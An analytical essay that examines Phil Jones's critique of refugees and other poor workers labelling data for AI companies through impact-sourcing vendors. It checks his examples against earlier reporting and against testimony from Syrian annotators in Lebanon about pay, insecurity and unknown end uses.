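# Phil Jones on Refugees, Impact Sourcing and AI Data Labeling

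## What Phil Jones argues about refugees who label data

Phil Jones was a researcher at the UK think tank Autonomy when he published *Work Without the Worker: Labour in the Age of Platform Capitalism* (Verso Books, 2021), a study of the people who prepare data for artificial intelligence. Some of them are refugees. Jones argues that large technology companies draw cheap labor from camps and slums through intermediaries that disguise exploitation by describing the work as help.

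*Refugees help power machine learning advances at Microsoft, Facebook, and Amazon* (2021) is the most compact version of the argument. The technology news site Rest of World published it that September under the heading "Ideas". It is an excerpt from the book, not a report from the camps. Jones added to the argument in interviews with DigiLabour, a Brazilian research group on digital work, and with Alex Press, whose interview the American socialist magazine Jacobin ran as *Microworkers are "Disempowered to a Degree Previously Unseen in Capitalist History"*.

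### From the client to the worker

Data labeling means marking images, text, audio or video with the answers that a machine-learning system should learn. The Daily Nation article *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to programme self-driving cars* describes how Brenda, a 26-year-old single mother from the Kibera slum, does this work in Nairobi. She opens a street photograph and uses her mouse to outline nearly everything in it, including people, cars, road signs and lane markings. She also labels the sky as cloudy or bright. She zooms in to make sure every pixel has the right label, and a superior sends the image back if it falls short. Software for a self-driving car can use millions of such images to begin to recognize the same objects on a real road.

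Companies that want labeled data rarely employ workers like Brenda themselves. A client such as Google or Microsoft places an order with a vendor, in her case Samasource (later Sama), which trains and supervises the workers and delivers the finished data. Some arrangements involve more intermediaries. In "Grave Work", the fourth chapter of his book, Jones describes people who believe they are working for a website called YSense, when YSense is only an agent for Appen, a company that hosts tasks for Google.

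Jones uses the word "microwork" for two different arrangements. On a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients post tasks that last seconds or minutes, and strangers do them from home or an internet cafe for a small sum per finished task. At a vendor's delivery center, staff like Brenda work shifts in an office. Refugees have done both kinds of work, and some of what Jones writes about platforms does not apply to the offices.

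### Impact sourcing and "give work, not aid"

Impact sourcing is outsourcing in which the vendor picks workers because they are poor, displaced or otherwise shut out of jobs, with the stated aim of benefiting them. The consultancy Monitor Group named and measured the field in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Job Creation Through Building the Field of Impact Sourcing* (2011). The practice predates the report, as the non-profit Digital Divide Data started in 2001 and Samasource in 2008. Monitor estimated that about 144,000 people worked in impact sourcing in 2010, using a broad definition that included call-center staff in south London and university graduates in rural India.

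After interviewing 21 customers or their agents, Monitor's consultants concluded that only a small proportion of clients used impact sourcing mainly to support a social cause. An impact-sourcing vendor typically charged 40 percent less than an established outsourcer in a city, partly because poor people cost less to employ and would take on small or part-time jobs that ordinary outsourcers did not want. The consultants also reported that workers' incomes rose by between 40 and 200 percent.

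The moral case came mainly from Leila Janah, the founder of Samasource, who worked with the Rockefeller Foundation on the idea. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) recount in *The poverty of ethical AI* that she had seen outsourcing make billions for a few businessmen and asked whether a company could reverse the model so that a few more dollars went to the poorest. She first planned a for-profit marketplace, then set up a non-profit, which later became a for-profit company.

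In *Reversing Poverty By Giving People Work*, a talk at Stanford, Janah (2018) explained why she preferred jobs to charity. She said rich countries had sent sub-Saharan Africa a trillion dollars of aid in sixty years, while the real incomes of its poorest people stayed flat. She gave the example of Ken Kihara, who left a Kenyan boarding school with top marks but found no employer and went back to picking plastic and metal off rubbish heaps for about a dollar a day. Janah did not object to giving people cash, and cited evidence that poor families spend it well. But she argued that a job also brings stability, a community and the dignity of dealing with others as an equal partner. She added that taxes on wages give a government a reason to answer to its citizens.

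Samasource planned to include refugees almost from the start. Boing Boing's *Samasource* (2009) reported on Janah's trip to Dadaab, a group of camps in northeastern Kenya where 300,000 people lived in space meant for 90,000 and most could not get a work permit. The aid organization CARE picked sixteen trainees with some schooling and basic English. Janah taught them to do web searches, transcription and app testing, and they received tasks through the American crowdsourcing company Crowdflower. Years later, Kihara ran a Samasource pilot with the World Food Program in Beirut that trained Syrian refugees in digital work.

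### Jones's argument, step by step

Jones starts with the demand for labeled data, which self-driving cars, drones and chatbots all need in bulk. In the Rest of World excerpt, he writes that companies such as Tesla rarely produce it in-house and instead send the work to the Global South, where labor is cheap.

Vendors then look for people who will do the work. In Jones's telling, advocates such as Janah insist that these programs reach people despite their desperate circumstances. Jones answers that the programs often target people because of those circumstances, since someone in Kibera or a Kolkata shantytown can hardly protest against low pay or meager rights. Both sides agree that vendors look for poor people, and Janah told her Stanford audience that Samasource required new workers to be poor, but they disagree about the reason. Monitor's interviews support Jones about clients, most of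 whom wanted savings, but don't show what vendors wanted. A founder who hopes to reduce poverty and a client who hopes to cut costs can both be satisfied with the same hire, and Jones offers no document or testimony in the excerpt to show that vendors valued desperate workers because they were unlikely to protest.

Once hired, the workers have little say over their earnings. Jones told Jacobin that a client on a platform can reject finished work and the worker cannot appeal. Sometimes many people receive the same task, and only those whose answer matches the majority are paid. Jones calls this a move "from wage to wager". He told DigiLabour that nondisclosure agreements and the threat of a closed account make it hard for workers to organize. These claims all concern platforms, and in "Grave Work" Jones describes a workplace without managers or fellow workers. Brenda, however, had a superior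 checking her images and more than a thousand colleagues in the same building. Workers in both settings may well have little bargaining power, but the evidence about platforms does not establish this for workplaces like Brenda's.

Workers also cannot refuse a use that nobody tells them about. Jones's main example in "Grave Work" is Project Maven, a US Defense Department program for which Google developed software to sort drone video. Google passed the labeling to Figure Eight, whose workers marked buildings, humans and vehicles without learning who the client was or that the purpose was military. He also cites sociologists who interviewed people labeling roads and tracks for self-driving cars. Some thought the task was for a video game, others for a census of racetracks. Jones observes that a tailor in Bangladesh may not know which company will sell a shirt, but does know that it is a shirt.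 He concludes that refugees may be helping to build the surveillance and drone systems that authorities and armies use against people like them. In the excerpt, he says only that this is "perhaps" true of Syrians in Lebanon, and concedes that outsiders cannot establish with certainty what their labels are for.

Jones argues that the language of opportunity obscures all this. He treats Janah's phrase "virtual assembly line" as a euphemism. He complained to DigiLabour that vendors advertise opportunities for refugees when the real opportunity belongs to the technology companies, and that the business press had accepted this uncritically. The Mulago Foundation's *Leila Janah*, for example, speaks of connecting "jobless women, youth, and refugees" to dignified work on computers. But promoters did not hide the commercial side from everyone. When they launched a coalition to spread the practice,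 an executive of the business network BSR said in a Rockefeller Foundation announcement that impact sourcing "is not philanthropy" but a business practice. Companies could also learn about the price advantage from the field's own literature. If the humanitarian framing misled anyone, it was more likely donors and the public than clients.

Jones ends by comparing microwork programs to American prisons. Critics of those prisons speak of a "prison-industrial complex", an economy that benefits from keeping people locked up. He says the United States incarcerates a surplus population, mainly black, and compels it by law to work for little or nothing. He argues that microwork programs similarly draw on people confined to camps, slums or occupied territory, and so represent "the creep of something like a refugee-industrial complex". He also cites actual prison labor in Finland, where inmates label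 data for a recruitment company called Vainu.

Jones's comparison with prison labor fits the refugees' confinement and lack of alternatives, but a prison can order an inmate to work, while no law obliged anyone in Dadaab to label images. Kenyan law kept most refugees out of other jobs, and poverty pushed them to take this work. Jones allows for this difference when he writes that workers are compelled "through immiseration, or else law". In *Human Capital*, the historian Laura Robson traces the wider pattern he has in mind through a century of attempts to turn refugees into disposable migrant labor.

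### Surplus workers and a life beyond the wage

In the book, refugees are the extreme case of a larger thesis. Since the 1970s, Jones told Jacobin, industry has been able to produce more than it can sell. Companies moved factories to cheaper countries, and workers in rich ones shifted into services, where jobs and productivity grow slowly. Meanwhile, formerly communist and colonized countries opened their labor markets, and spending cuts and deregulation, often at the urging of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, pushed more people in poor countries into informal work. As a result, there are too few decent jobs for the people who need them. Many live in what Jones calls "subemployment", where work is so scarce and irregular that it barely differs from having none. In *The Mechanical Turk* (2021), another excerpt from the book, he puts the number of microworkers at around 20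 million. He sees microwork as a symptom of this crisis, whereas the World Bank sees it as a way out. "Grave Work" adds that the labels these surplus workers produce help to automate other people's jobs, which adds to the surplus.

Better-run vendors would therefore not be enough for Jones. He discusses strikes and deliberate bad labeling as ways for workers to push up pay, and Jacobin's *Big Tech's Algorithms Are Built With Invisible Labor*, a review of the book, mentions his proposals for wageless workers' centers and for providing goods such as health care outside the market. But the future he described to DigiLabour is "beyond the wage", with a basic income and more free time for everyone, and work and leisure shared equally. This is his clearest disagreement with Janah. Both start from people employers have no use for, but Janah wants to find them paid work because she thinks it confers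 dignity, while Jones wants their income to stop depending on whether anyone will hire them. In these interviews and excerpts, he does not explain who would pay a basic income to a stateless person in a camp, or what that person should live on until someone does.

### Janah's answers to the charge

Janah died in 2020, before the book came out, but her answers to earlier critics cover much of the same ground. When people accused her of running a "virtual sweatshop", she told Boing Boing that she found it funny. She argued that computer work was about the best job possible for someone whose other choices were working in a quarry or a field, and that it showed people who had always been told they were worthless that this was untrue. At Stanford she said that Samasource raised incomes by nearly 400 percent on average and that the gain lasted three years after people left. Those figures came from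 the company's own surveys. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later tested the effect on earnings in a randomized trial.

The Daily Nation reported that Samasource looked for people who earned about $2 a day and paid them about $9. Janah agreed that this was cost-effective for clients. She said that paying substantially more would "distort local labour markets" and could drive up the cost of housing and food where the workers lived.

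This is the weakest of her replies. She gave no figures for the effect, and it is hard to see how higher wages for about a thousand people in one Nairobi office would raise rents across a slum with hundreds of thousands of residents. The principle is also awkward for a company with her aims. If pay must stay close to local earnings, vendors must pay less in poorer neighborhoods, and the client or the vendor keeps most of the difference between a Kibera wage and a Californian one, which is close to what Jones objects to. Her comparison with the quarry is much stronger, and Jones does not really deny it.

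### Taking advantage of people without making them poorer

Jones concedes in the Rest of World excerpt that microwork is "safer than the worst informal work, and in some cases more lucrative". This is hard to reconcile with his statement, a paragraph earlier, that it pays just enough to keep a person alive. If labeling images is better than the alternatives, his objection must be that someone takes unfair advantage of refugees, not that the job leaves them worse off than they were without it.

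Philosophers recognize that these are separate wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and notes that it can either harm the victim or leave both sides better off. The entry retells John Locke's example of the second kind, in which a merchant meets the captain of a ship in distress and charges him £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100, knowing that he must pay. The captain gains from the purchase because he might otherwise lose the ship, but the merchant has still acted unjustly.

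Defenders of sweatshops reply with what Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, calls the "non-worseness claim". If a worker agrees to a job and is better off with it than without it, then hiring her cannot be morally worse than leaving her alone. The claim has real force in Dadaab. Thousands of companies never offered anyone there work, and it seems perverse to condemn the one that did. But the worse refugees' lives get, the easier this standard is to meet, because almost any wage is an improvement on going without. Donor countries have been cutting humanitarian budgets, and openDemocracy describes refugees as left with the choice to "work, or go without".

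Whether Jones is right about unfairness depends on the standard of fairness, which wage data can't settle. For Locke the just price was the going market rate, and by that standard Samasource did nothing wrong in Nairobi, because it paid its recruits several times what they had earned before. Janah's argument about local labor markets rests on the same idea. Jones's criticism requires a different standard, broadly that of Karl Marx, who held that workers without property must sell their labor or starve, and that employers keep part of the value those workers produce. On this view, the local rate is not a standard of fairness, because it reflects the war, work bans and collapse of other employment that leave people unable to bargain, and the unfairness lies more in the rules of the system than in any single contract. Many economists and philosophers reject Marx's account of value, though some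 of his defenders think the charge of exploitation holds without it.

Jones's complaint about secrecy is in one respect stronger than his other complaints. The sweatshop defense relies on the worker's consent, and people who think they are tagging pictures of streets cannot properly consent to help build a targeting system, however much they are paid. A reader who does not object to market wages could agree with Jones about secrecy and reject the rest of his argument.

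Most of the other steps in Jones's argument are factual claims. He says that vendors were operating in the camps he names and paid piece rates at the level he describes, and that workers could not complain without losing the job and did not know what their labels were for. He had little evidence for several of these claims. He told DigiLabour that "there is actually very little recent information" on which camps the companies work in or what they pay, partly because the companies had stopped publishing reports on their activities, and he called for journalists to investigate.

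## Where Jones's examples come from

Jones neither names nor quotes any refugees in the Rest of World excerpt, so readers have to find earlier accounts of the same places and programs to judge his examples. The endnotes to "Grave Work", a different part of his book, show that he relied on news reports, company websites and academic studies. But he mentions Dadaab there only in passing and without a note, and none of those notes concerns the Shatila camp in Lebanon, his other main example. The notes to the excerpted part of the book may well credit some of the articles discussed below.

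### Dadaab

The excerpt opens with a woman crossing the "vast, dusty site" of the Dadaab camp to a central hut lined with computers. Jones writes in the present tense that her day's work might include labeling videos, transcribing audio or showing algorithms how to identify photos of cats. The scene closely resembles one in a June 2011 BBC report by Stephanie Hegarty, who described a hut of computers on a "vast and dusty site" at Dadaab. Authors often build scenes on earlier reporting, so the likeness matters mainly because of the date. Hegarty reported that Samasource had trained 90 refugees since 2009 and that they were out of work again. If her report was Jones's source, he used the present tense for work that had ended ten years before he published.

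The work did once exist. Boing Boing reported in 2009 that Janah got the idea from an Oxfam report, which mentioned a computer lab that a Dutch non-profit had set up in the camps. The computers came from China and were adapted to withstand heat and dust. Janah spent an hour teaching the first trainees how Samasource would work, while Lukas Biewald of Crowdflower followed their progress from California. Two days later, Biewald told her that their results were as good as those of his for-profit clients, and sometimes better. One trainee, a 24-year-old Sudanese man named Paul Parach, used some of his earnings to buy phone credit and began sending Janah text messages.

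Jones is right that refugees in Dadaab did paid digital work in a computer room. It is less certain that they did the tasks he lists. Boing Boing lists searches, transcription, virtual assistance and app testing, and only transcription is also on Jones's list. Jones says only that a day's work "might" include the cat photos and videos, so they may come from another source or may illustrate what data labeling usually involves.

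Neither account establishes what the refugees earned. Jones calls the pay a pittance, but Boing Boing reported that Samasource's workers had made more than they would in years of 50-cent-a-day labor at the camp. Its other figures make this doubtful as a general claim. Samasource then had 520 workers in six countries and had made a little over $250,000 in sales, or about $480 per worker. The average worker could have earned even two years' worth of camp wages only if about three-quarters of that money had gone to workers. The claim could still be true of a few, since some people surely got more work than others.

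Jones also calls this "clickwork" one of the few formal options for Dadaab's residents. They did have few, because most could not get a work permit. But Samasource had only 90 trainees in a population of around 300,000, so it was not an option for nearly everyone else in the camps.

Online work later returned to Dadaab in the form of freelancing. The International Trade Centre (ITC), a joint agency of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, paid for training in it. The Norwegian Refugee Council coordinated the training, and Samasource's digital literacy program taught it. According to ITC's *Connecting Somali refugees and Kenyans to global markets for freelance services*, the three-week course covered internet research and Microsoft Office. Trainers also helped people set up profiles on freelancing sites such as Upwork and Guru, and warned them about hackers and fake jobs. Seventy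 refugees and local Kenyans had graduated, about one in five of them women.

Seven of the seventy had recently received interview invitations on Upwork. One of them, Salim, had translated text for an app from English into Swahili and Somali. "Looking for a job on Upwork is hard, but I never quit", he said. Trainees received nothing for attending beyond some help with transport, and ITC said it wanted to encourage people to "hustle" for income.

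In 2009, Samasource found the clients and passed tasks to its trainees. Under the ITC scheme, graduates had to compete with freelancers around the world for jobs, and anyone who won none had spent three weeks on the course for no pay. That is closer to the insecurity Jones describes than the 2009 program was. But the jobs were not data labeling. ITC's examples are spreadsheets, translation, voiceovers and getting friends to like a company's Facebook page. They show that aid agencies still saw online work as an answer for Dadaab, but not that refugees there were still preparing data for machine learning.

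### Shatila

After Kenya, Jones's next example is the Shatila camp in Lebanon. He writes that its largely Syrian population must change their sleeping patterns to suit firms in distant time zones. They spend their nights labeling footage of urban areas with words such as "house", "shop" and "car", and in doing so they map the streets where they once lived.

The earliest account of the disrupted sleep appears to be Miranda Hall's openDemocracy article *#Tech4Worse*. A notice from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Digital labour platforms can be exploitative* (2017), dates the article to 7 December 2017. Hall wrote that refugees in Shatila had to adjust their sleep to the demands of Western capital. Teenagers kept their phones on loud overnight so they could respond at any hour, or drank energy drinks and stayed up. But Hall describes different work, ranging "from freelance programming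 to online games with virtual currencies", and mentions neither street footage nor drones. Near the end of the article, Hall does say that workers in Syrian refugee camps perform repetitive microtasks, but doesn't name a camp or a task.

Some of these people did not think they were working. Another version of Hall's article, published that month in Jacobin as *The Ghost of the Mechanical Turk*, describes Syrians in Shatila who played online games for leisure. They complained that other players saw their Arab names or broken English and took them for "gold-farmers", who play to sell virtual goods for real money. A teenager who stays up all night gaming is very different from the labeler Jones describes.

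Jones may have had a separate source for the labeling, or he may have combined Hall's account of Shatila with reports about drones from elsewhere. In his notes to "Grave Work", he cites an article by Lee Fang in The Intercept for the labeling of drone video under Project Maven. He also refers readers to the website of Scale, a labeling company that he says recruits across the Middle East for work on automated drones. He does not connect either source with Shatila.

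Jones writes that these labels are "perhaps" used in military drones, but he states as fact that people in Shatila spend their nights labeling footage and that it shows the streets they fled. These two claims lack an earlier source. In "Grave Work" he also drops the caution about what the labels are for, and writes that refugees on microwork sites are "effectively forced to create the very technology that directly oppresses them". Syrians who labeled images in Lebanon have since described the work themselves, and their testimony is better evidence than Hall's article or Jones's.

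### M2Work and the Palestinians

Jones's next example is M2Work, which he describes as a project of Nokia and the World Bank that targets jobless Palestinians. He says its goal is to bring new kinds of microwork to "the most underprivileged people in the world". He also says the Bank "undoubtedly" sees Palestinian unemployment of 30 percent as an opportunity to tap cheap labor.

Nokia and infoDev, a World Bank program for technology entrepreneurs, ran a contest called M2Work, short for "mobile microwork". They asked for ideas for microwork that people could do on a phone, because microworkers needed computers, which were expensive, while people in developing countries already had about five billion mobile phones. Britain's aid department, DFID (2012), supported the contest and announced its launch in the first week of February 2012. Entries were due by 2 April.

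The contest received 939 entries. On 17 May, according to the World Bank's *Using Mobile Phones for Job Creation* (2012), the $20,000 grand prize went to Aadhar Bhalinge of India, who proposed a subscription service with live traffic updates from rickshaw drivers. Second place went to an Armenian app for reforestation. The six finalists received business coaching, and infoDev promised to help turn their ideas into companies. Palestinians do not appear in either announcement. Some of the ideas might have created jobs later, but the contest itself did not. Jones wrote about it in the present tense nine years after it ended.

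The phrase Jones quotes matches one in the World Bank's *From millions of tasks to thousands of jobs*, a blog post promoting the competition. The post says that even "the most underprivileged people in the world" increasingly have access to a phone. Jones instead uses the phrase to describe the project's aim. This does not distort the aim much, because the post also says that M2Work should help the "bottom billions" into the digital economy.

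The same post supports Jones on a more important point, listing low labor costs among the features that make microwork suitable for developing countries because they give workers there a competitive advantage. Jones says much the same about cheap labor, but as an indictment. The post also concedes that new blue-collar jobs may not lead to lasting development if workers build no long-term skills, which is one of Jones's complaints about microwork.

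The connection with Palestinians appears in Hall's openDemocracy article, which presented M2Work as an attempt to use the internet to get around the checkpoints and borders that keep Palestinians from jobs. Hall gave the same unemployment figure of 30 percent and called it the highest rate in the world, a claim Jacobin qualified with "by some measures". The article's stronger evidence comes from a 2014 World Bank report, which Hall quotes as calling Gaza and the West Bank "particularly relevant" for microwork, with "limited risks" that employers would have to pay full-time benefits or a minimum wage. If Hall represents the report fairly, the Bank did consider Palestinians as a source of cheap and lightly protected labor, and Jones would have made a better case by citing it instead of M2Work.

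Two of Jones's general arguments also have precedents in Hall's article. Hall wrote that digital labor schemes depend on crises such as the occupation instead of overcoming them, and compared the schemes with the prison-industrial complex. Jones may credit Hall in his notes. Because Jones probably drew on Hall's article, the two articles should not count as independent accounts of what happens in the Middle East.

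### Lifelong, Mechanical Turk and Venezuela

Three other claims in the Rest of World excerpt remain unchecked. They may be true, but for now they rest on Jones's word.

The first concerns Lifelong, which Jones describes as an NGO run by the company Deepen AI. He says it trains Syrian refugees to annotate data "for the likes of Google and Amazon". This should be easier to confirm than the scene in Shatila because he names both the NGO and the company. His wording doesn't make clear whether Google and Amazon were customers or just examples of the kind of company that buys such data.

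Jones also writes that Sama "actively recruits refugees to work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk". He was more cautious in his interview with DigiLabour, saying that "it appears" some impact-sourcing companies had supplied refugees to sites like Mechanical Turk, but he did not name them. Something similar certainly happened in Dadaab, where Samasource's trainees received their tasks through Crowdflower. But Crowdflower is a different crowdsourcing company, and a trial with sixteen people in 2009 does not show what Sama was doing in 2021.

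If Jones were right, it would matter for the workers because of the uncertain hours more than the hourly rate. Hall, writing in openDemocracy, puts the median on Mechanical Turk at $1.38 an hour. Eight hours at that rate would bring in about $11, slightly more than the roughly $9 a day that the BBC reported in 2018 for Samasource's workers in Nairobi. But few people on Mechanical Turk could count on eight paid hours. Jones told DigiLabour that workers on microwork sites spend more time looking for paid tasks than doing them. A refugee sent to Mechanical Turk would bear that risk, unlike someone on a shift in Nairobi.

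Jones writes that in 2018 Venezuelans labeled "more than 75%" of the data that companies like Tesla use to train driverless vehicles. Inflation in Venezuela was heading for one million percent, and many newly unemployed people, including former middle-class professionals, turned to platforms such as Hive, Scale and Mighty AI, where they often earned less than a dollar an hour.

The figure probably comes from Florian Schmidt's 2019 study of crowdsourced data for self-driving cars. Its meaning depends on what Schmidt counted. If three-quarters of the people registered on one or two platforms were Venezuelan, Venezuelans might still have labeled a different share of the images, since some people sign up and do little. Even a count of the images on those platforms would leave out the driving data produced in vendors' offices. Brenda, for example, was outlining cars and road signs in Nairobi in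 the same period. Read literally, Jones's sentence covers the whole industry, and a figure for a few platforms could not support that.

These Venezuelans also differ from the people in his other examples. In the excerpt, they are working in their own country during an economic collapse, not living in refugee camps, and they joined the platforms without being recruited by an impact-sourcing vendor. Their case supports his wider argument that data companies benefit when an economy fails and people become desperate for income, but not his claims that companies recruit in refugee camps or disguise the work as aid. Jones acknowledges that he is speculating, though "with some certainty", when he says that Google, Uber and Tesla did well out of the crisis.

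### The missing records

Jones acknowledged that his information was incomplete. When DigiLabour asked how refugees come to work for crowdsourcing platforms, he named Sama and another vendor, CloudFactory, and said that such companies set up programs in camps, supply computers and train people. But he also said that recent information on camps and wages was scarce, and that it was very hard to get a precise picture of workspaces in camps. The excerpt's description of cramped and airless rooms strewn with cables and loose wires does not reflect this difficulty.

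Jones says these vendors stopped publishing reports. They may well have wanted to avoid scrutiny, but they may also have stopped because their programs had ended, as Hegarty's account suggests could have happened in Dadaab. The lack of reports therefore doesn't show that refugees were still doing the work in 2021.

Jones wanted journalists to look into "the concrete conditions" of the people in these programs. Pay records, dates of operation and the names of clients would settle most of the questions his examples leave open.

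## What Syrian refugees in Lebanon say about the work

The closest direct evidence on Jones's Lebanese example is Roukaya Al Hammada's *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks* (2024), published three years after the Rest of World excerpt. Al Hammada, a Syrian refugee in Lebanon, describes her work labeling images. She has a degree in medical laboratory technology and leads a team of ten annotators, all graduates. Their work comes from Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise that offers paid labeling projects to people affected by war. She interviewed her team for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own working conditions.

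Al Hammada's report covers one team at one vendor. She assigns the team's daily tasks and writes that during a project she "cannot tolerate excuses", so her colleagues may have held back complaints about how she runs the team. She also sits on the vendor's Beneficiary Advisory Board, a panel of workers' representatives, and depends on the vendor for income. That gives her a reason to soften her criticism of it, though she says openly that she is campaigning for better conditions. She does not say that anyone was in Shatila, and she does not mention night work or footage of Syrian streets.

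Refugees in Lebanon were already labeling data when Jones published. Nowar Rahmani of Techfugees Lebanon, which helps refugees find digital work, describes a three-day course that the group organized with Humans in the Loop in March 2021. More than 20 trainees then spent five weeks classifying data for pay. Jones was right that such work existed, but this was a small pilot.

### Shut out of other jobs

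Lebanon has not signed the 1951 Refugee Convention. Al Hammada writes that Syrians registered with the United Nations refugee agency can get work permits only in agriculture, construction and cleaning, and that permits are expensive. Many graduates work illegally, so they have little recourse when an employer cheats them. One refugee earned $50 a day monitoring aid projects while a less qualified non-Syrian colleague earned $200. A research company promised another refugee $800 for collecting data, but paid her $300 after a laptop fault made her late. When she objected, the company told her she had no contract because a Syrian could not legally do the job.

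Both jobs help explain why the annotators welcomed labeling work, though neither involved it. Al Hammada felt she had "returned to life" when her first paid project arrived. Hala, a colleague with a degree in English literature, says the projects became her only source of income.

Refugees also cannot open bank accounts in Lebanon, which keeps them off many of the platforms Jones criticizes. One annotator signed up with Appen, gave a friend's payment account in Iraq and earned two dollars for transcribing each recording of up to 15 seconds. Appen would not release the money because the names on the two accounts did not match. The friend had to open an Appen account, redo the tasks and send the earnings by Western Union. Jones describes platforms as places where workers have almost no power, yet Al Hammada's colleagues were trying to get onto them. *Digital Livelihoods Undone* (2022), a field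 report in the Journal of Humanitarian Affairs, disputes the hope that online work lets refugees get around Lebanon's restrictions, and the annotator's experience with Appen illustrates why it may not.

### How a project runs

Humans in the Loop sends the team a client's guidelines, which often don't cover every case in the images. Annotators never speak to the client directly and instead send their questions through the vendor. Their work must be at least 97 percent accurate, and they get no extra pay for correcting work that falls short.

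Sometimes the client is dissatisfied after delivery and sends clearer instructions. The annotators must then repeat the work, even though Humans in the Loop had already checked it. Because electricity and internet are unreliable, some annotators spend $10 to $30 on a stable connection for a project that may pay only $40 to $150. Pay goes through a partner organization in Lebanon and sometimes takes two months to arrive.

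The vendor, Humans in the Loop, had published similar complaints years earlier. Its *Impact report 2019* draws on interviews with 17 or 18 annotators in several countries (it gives both numbers). Some complained that clients changed the instructions halfway through a project and made them redo finished work. Although 83 percent were looking for other jobs because annotation was unstable, 13 had recommended the work to friends. The vendor's staff helped run these interviews, so the complaints in Lebanon probably did not come only from an unusually unhappy team.

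### What 10,000 images pay

Al Hammada's team usually gets "cleaning" projects, in which annotators remove unwanted images from a dataset. These pay between €0.014 and €0.04 per image. One annotator reports finishing 10,000 images at the lower rate, for a total of €140. The annotator says such projects last 7 to 14 days and take 4 to 7 hours a day. That is 28 to 98 hours of work, or about €1.40 to €5 an hour.

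| Time spent on 10,000 images | Seconds per image | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 10 | €5.00 |
| 35 hours | 13 | €4.00 |
| 50 hours | 18 | €2.80 |
| 98 hours | 35 | €1.43 |

The middle rows correspond to two pay standards. According to *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025), Humans in the Loop promised at least €4 an hour in 2024, and the estimated living wage in Lebanon was €2.80 an hour in early 2025. An annotator who needed more than 13 seconds per image would have earned less than the promised minimum, and one who needed more than 18 would have earned less than the living wage. Even the slowest would have earned more than Lebanon's minimum wage of about €1 an hour.

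These figures are before expenses. A $30 connection would use up about a fifth of the €140, and repeating the whole project would halve the hourly rate. The vendor bases its price per image on the average time the task takes in short trials run by partner organizations. These trials can easily leave out the time spent on later corrections, and a price based on an average leaves slower workers earning less than the minimum. The annotator's estimate is also rough, because the annotator gave a range of hours for cleaning projects in general, not a timed record of this one.

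The shortage of work matters at least as much as the hourly rate. Al Hammada's team sometimes gets only one project every few months. Humans in the Loop's *2025 Social Impact Report* gives average annotator pay across all its locations as €1,421 for the year. At the report's minimum rate of €4.80 an hour, that is fewer than 300 hours of work, or less than six hours a week. A full-time job at Lebanon's minimum wage would have paid about €2,170 that year. The vendor does not give a separate average for Lebanon, and some annotators may have had other income, but few people could live on this work alone.

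### "A marginalized group"

One of Al Hammada's colleagues describes the unpaid repeat work, then asks whether the vendor gives them these tasks to support refugees or because they are "a marginalized group that cannot demand their rights". Jones and Janah disagreed on this question.

In 2019 Humans in the Loop introduced a points system in Bulgaria to decide who should get new projects first. The vendor said it wanted to give work to "those who need them the most", and it also considered people's skills and past results. An asylum seeker living in a camp received four points, a refugee three and a citizen one. Someone without a job received four points and someone with a full-time job one. Women got an extra point, and anyone with dependents got one for each.

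The system confirms that this vendor chose people because they were in need, but it doesn't confirm that the vendor wanted workers too desperate to complain. Still, someone with no other income is less able to turn down a bad project.

The annotators in Lebanon describe this weakness. An unemployed interior designer says she cannot refuse a project even when she is busy, because she does not know when the next one will come. Until April 2025, an annotator who promised to be available and then withdrew could receive a "strike", and three strikes meant six months without work. Alyanak and colleagues report that the vendor now makes exceptions for people who can document an illness, caregiving duties or another emergency. Al Hammada's report extends Jones's argument about bargaining power from platform workers to a vendor's freelancers, but not to salaried staff like those at Sama.

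The annotators blame the technology industry, but they also repeatedly blame Lebanese law. An electrical engineer who could legally work as an engineer would probably not sort images for €0.014 each. One annotator makes this point in the sentence Al Hammada used as her title. Humans in the Loop did not impose the ban on other jobs, but the vendor and its clients benefit from the cheap, educated labor that the ban creates.

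Al Hammada's proposals would mostly make the work better and more plentiful. She wants the vendor to agree on a number of projects per month or year, and banks to open accounts for refugees. She also suggests unions or workers' councils so that annotators can negotiate together, and one of her colleagues wants direct contact with clients. Jones would welcome the unions, but he hopes for a future "beyond the wage", while these workers are asking for a regular wage.

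Conditions inside Syria can be worse. Yasser Alrayes writes in *From Energy Crises to Earnings Cuts*, published by Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, that places in Damascus with electricity and internet charge $0.50 to $1.50 an hour, about as much as data workers there earn. Hind, a data worker, spent eight hours a day for a month on a self-driving car project. The pay terms then changed, and she received less than she had spent on power and internet. When a client rejects a batch of work, Alrayes says, the whole team loses pay. Alrayes is an annotator and, like Al Hammada, a researcher for the Data Workers' Inquiry. He does not name the vendors involved, so his examples are not evidence against Humans in the Loop.

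### What the images are for

Al Hammada does not say what clients did with the images her team sorted. The best evidence about refugees who did not know what their labels were for comes from Bulgaria. In June 2019, Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who later led the Data Workers' Inquiry, met a 21-year-old Syrian called Fatma at a labeling company in Sofia. Miceli's *I hope this isn't for weapons* (2024) recounts that the company had recruited Fatma in a refugee camp and that she was separating trees, cars, people, roads and buildings in satellite images.

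Miceli asked whether the images could be of Syria. Neither woman could be sure, but Fatma said that the buildings and vehicles looked familiar, then whispered, "I hope this isn't for weapons."

Fatma's manager told Miceli that the company had turned down weapons projects, partly because its workers had lived through conflict. The satellite images were for a central European firm developing systems that fly aircraft automatically. Miceli found on the client's website that it also offered its technology for drones, including for surveillance. She does not name the labeling company, but her description closely fits Humans in the Loop, which is based in Sofia and had Syrian refugees labeling satellite images at the time.

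Fatma's case is the closest available match to Jones's claim about refugees and drones. A Syrian refugee labeled satellite images without knowing their purpose, for a client whose technology could be used in drones. The case does not show that her labels went into a drone, that any military used them or that the images were of Syria. Miceli later writes more definitely, in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, that refugees in Bulgaria labeled images "for drones and swarm technologies". The 2024 article is the safer source because it explains what she knew and how she knew it.

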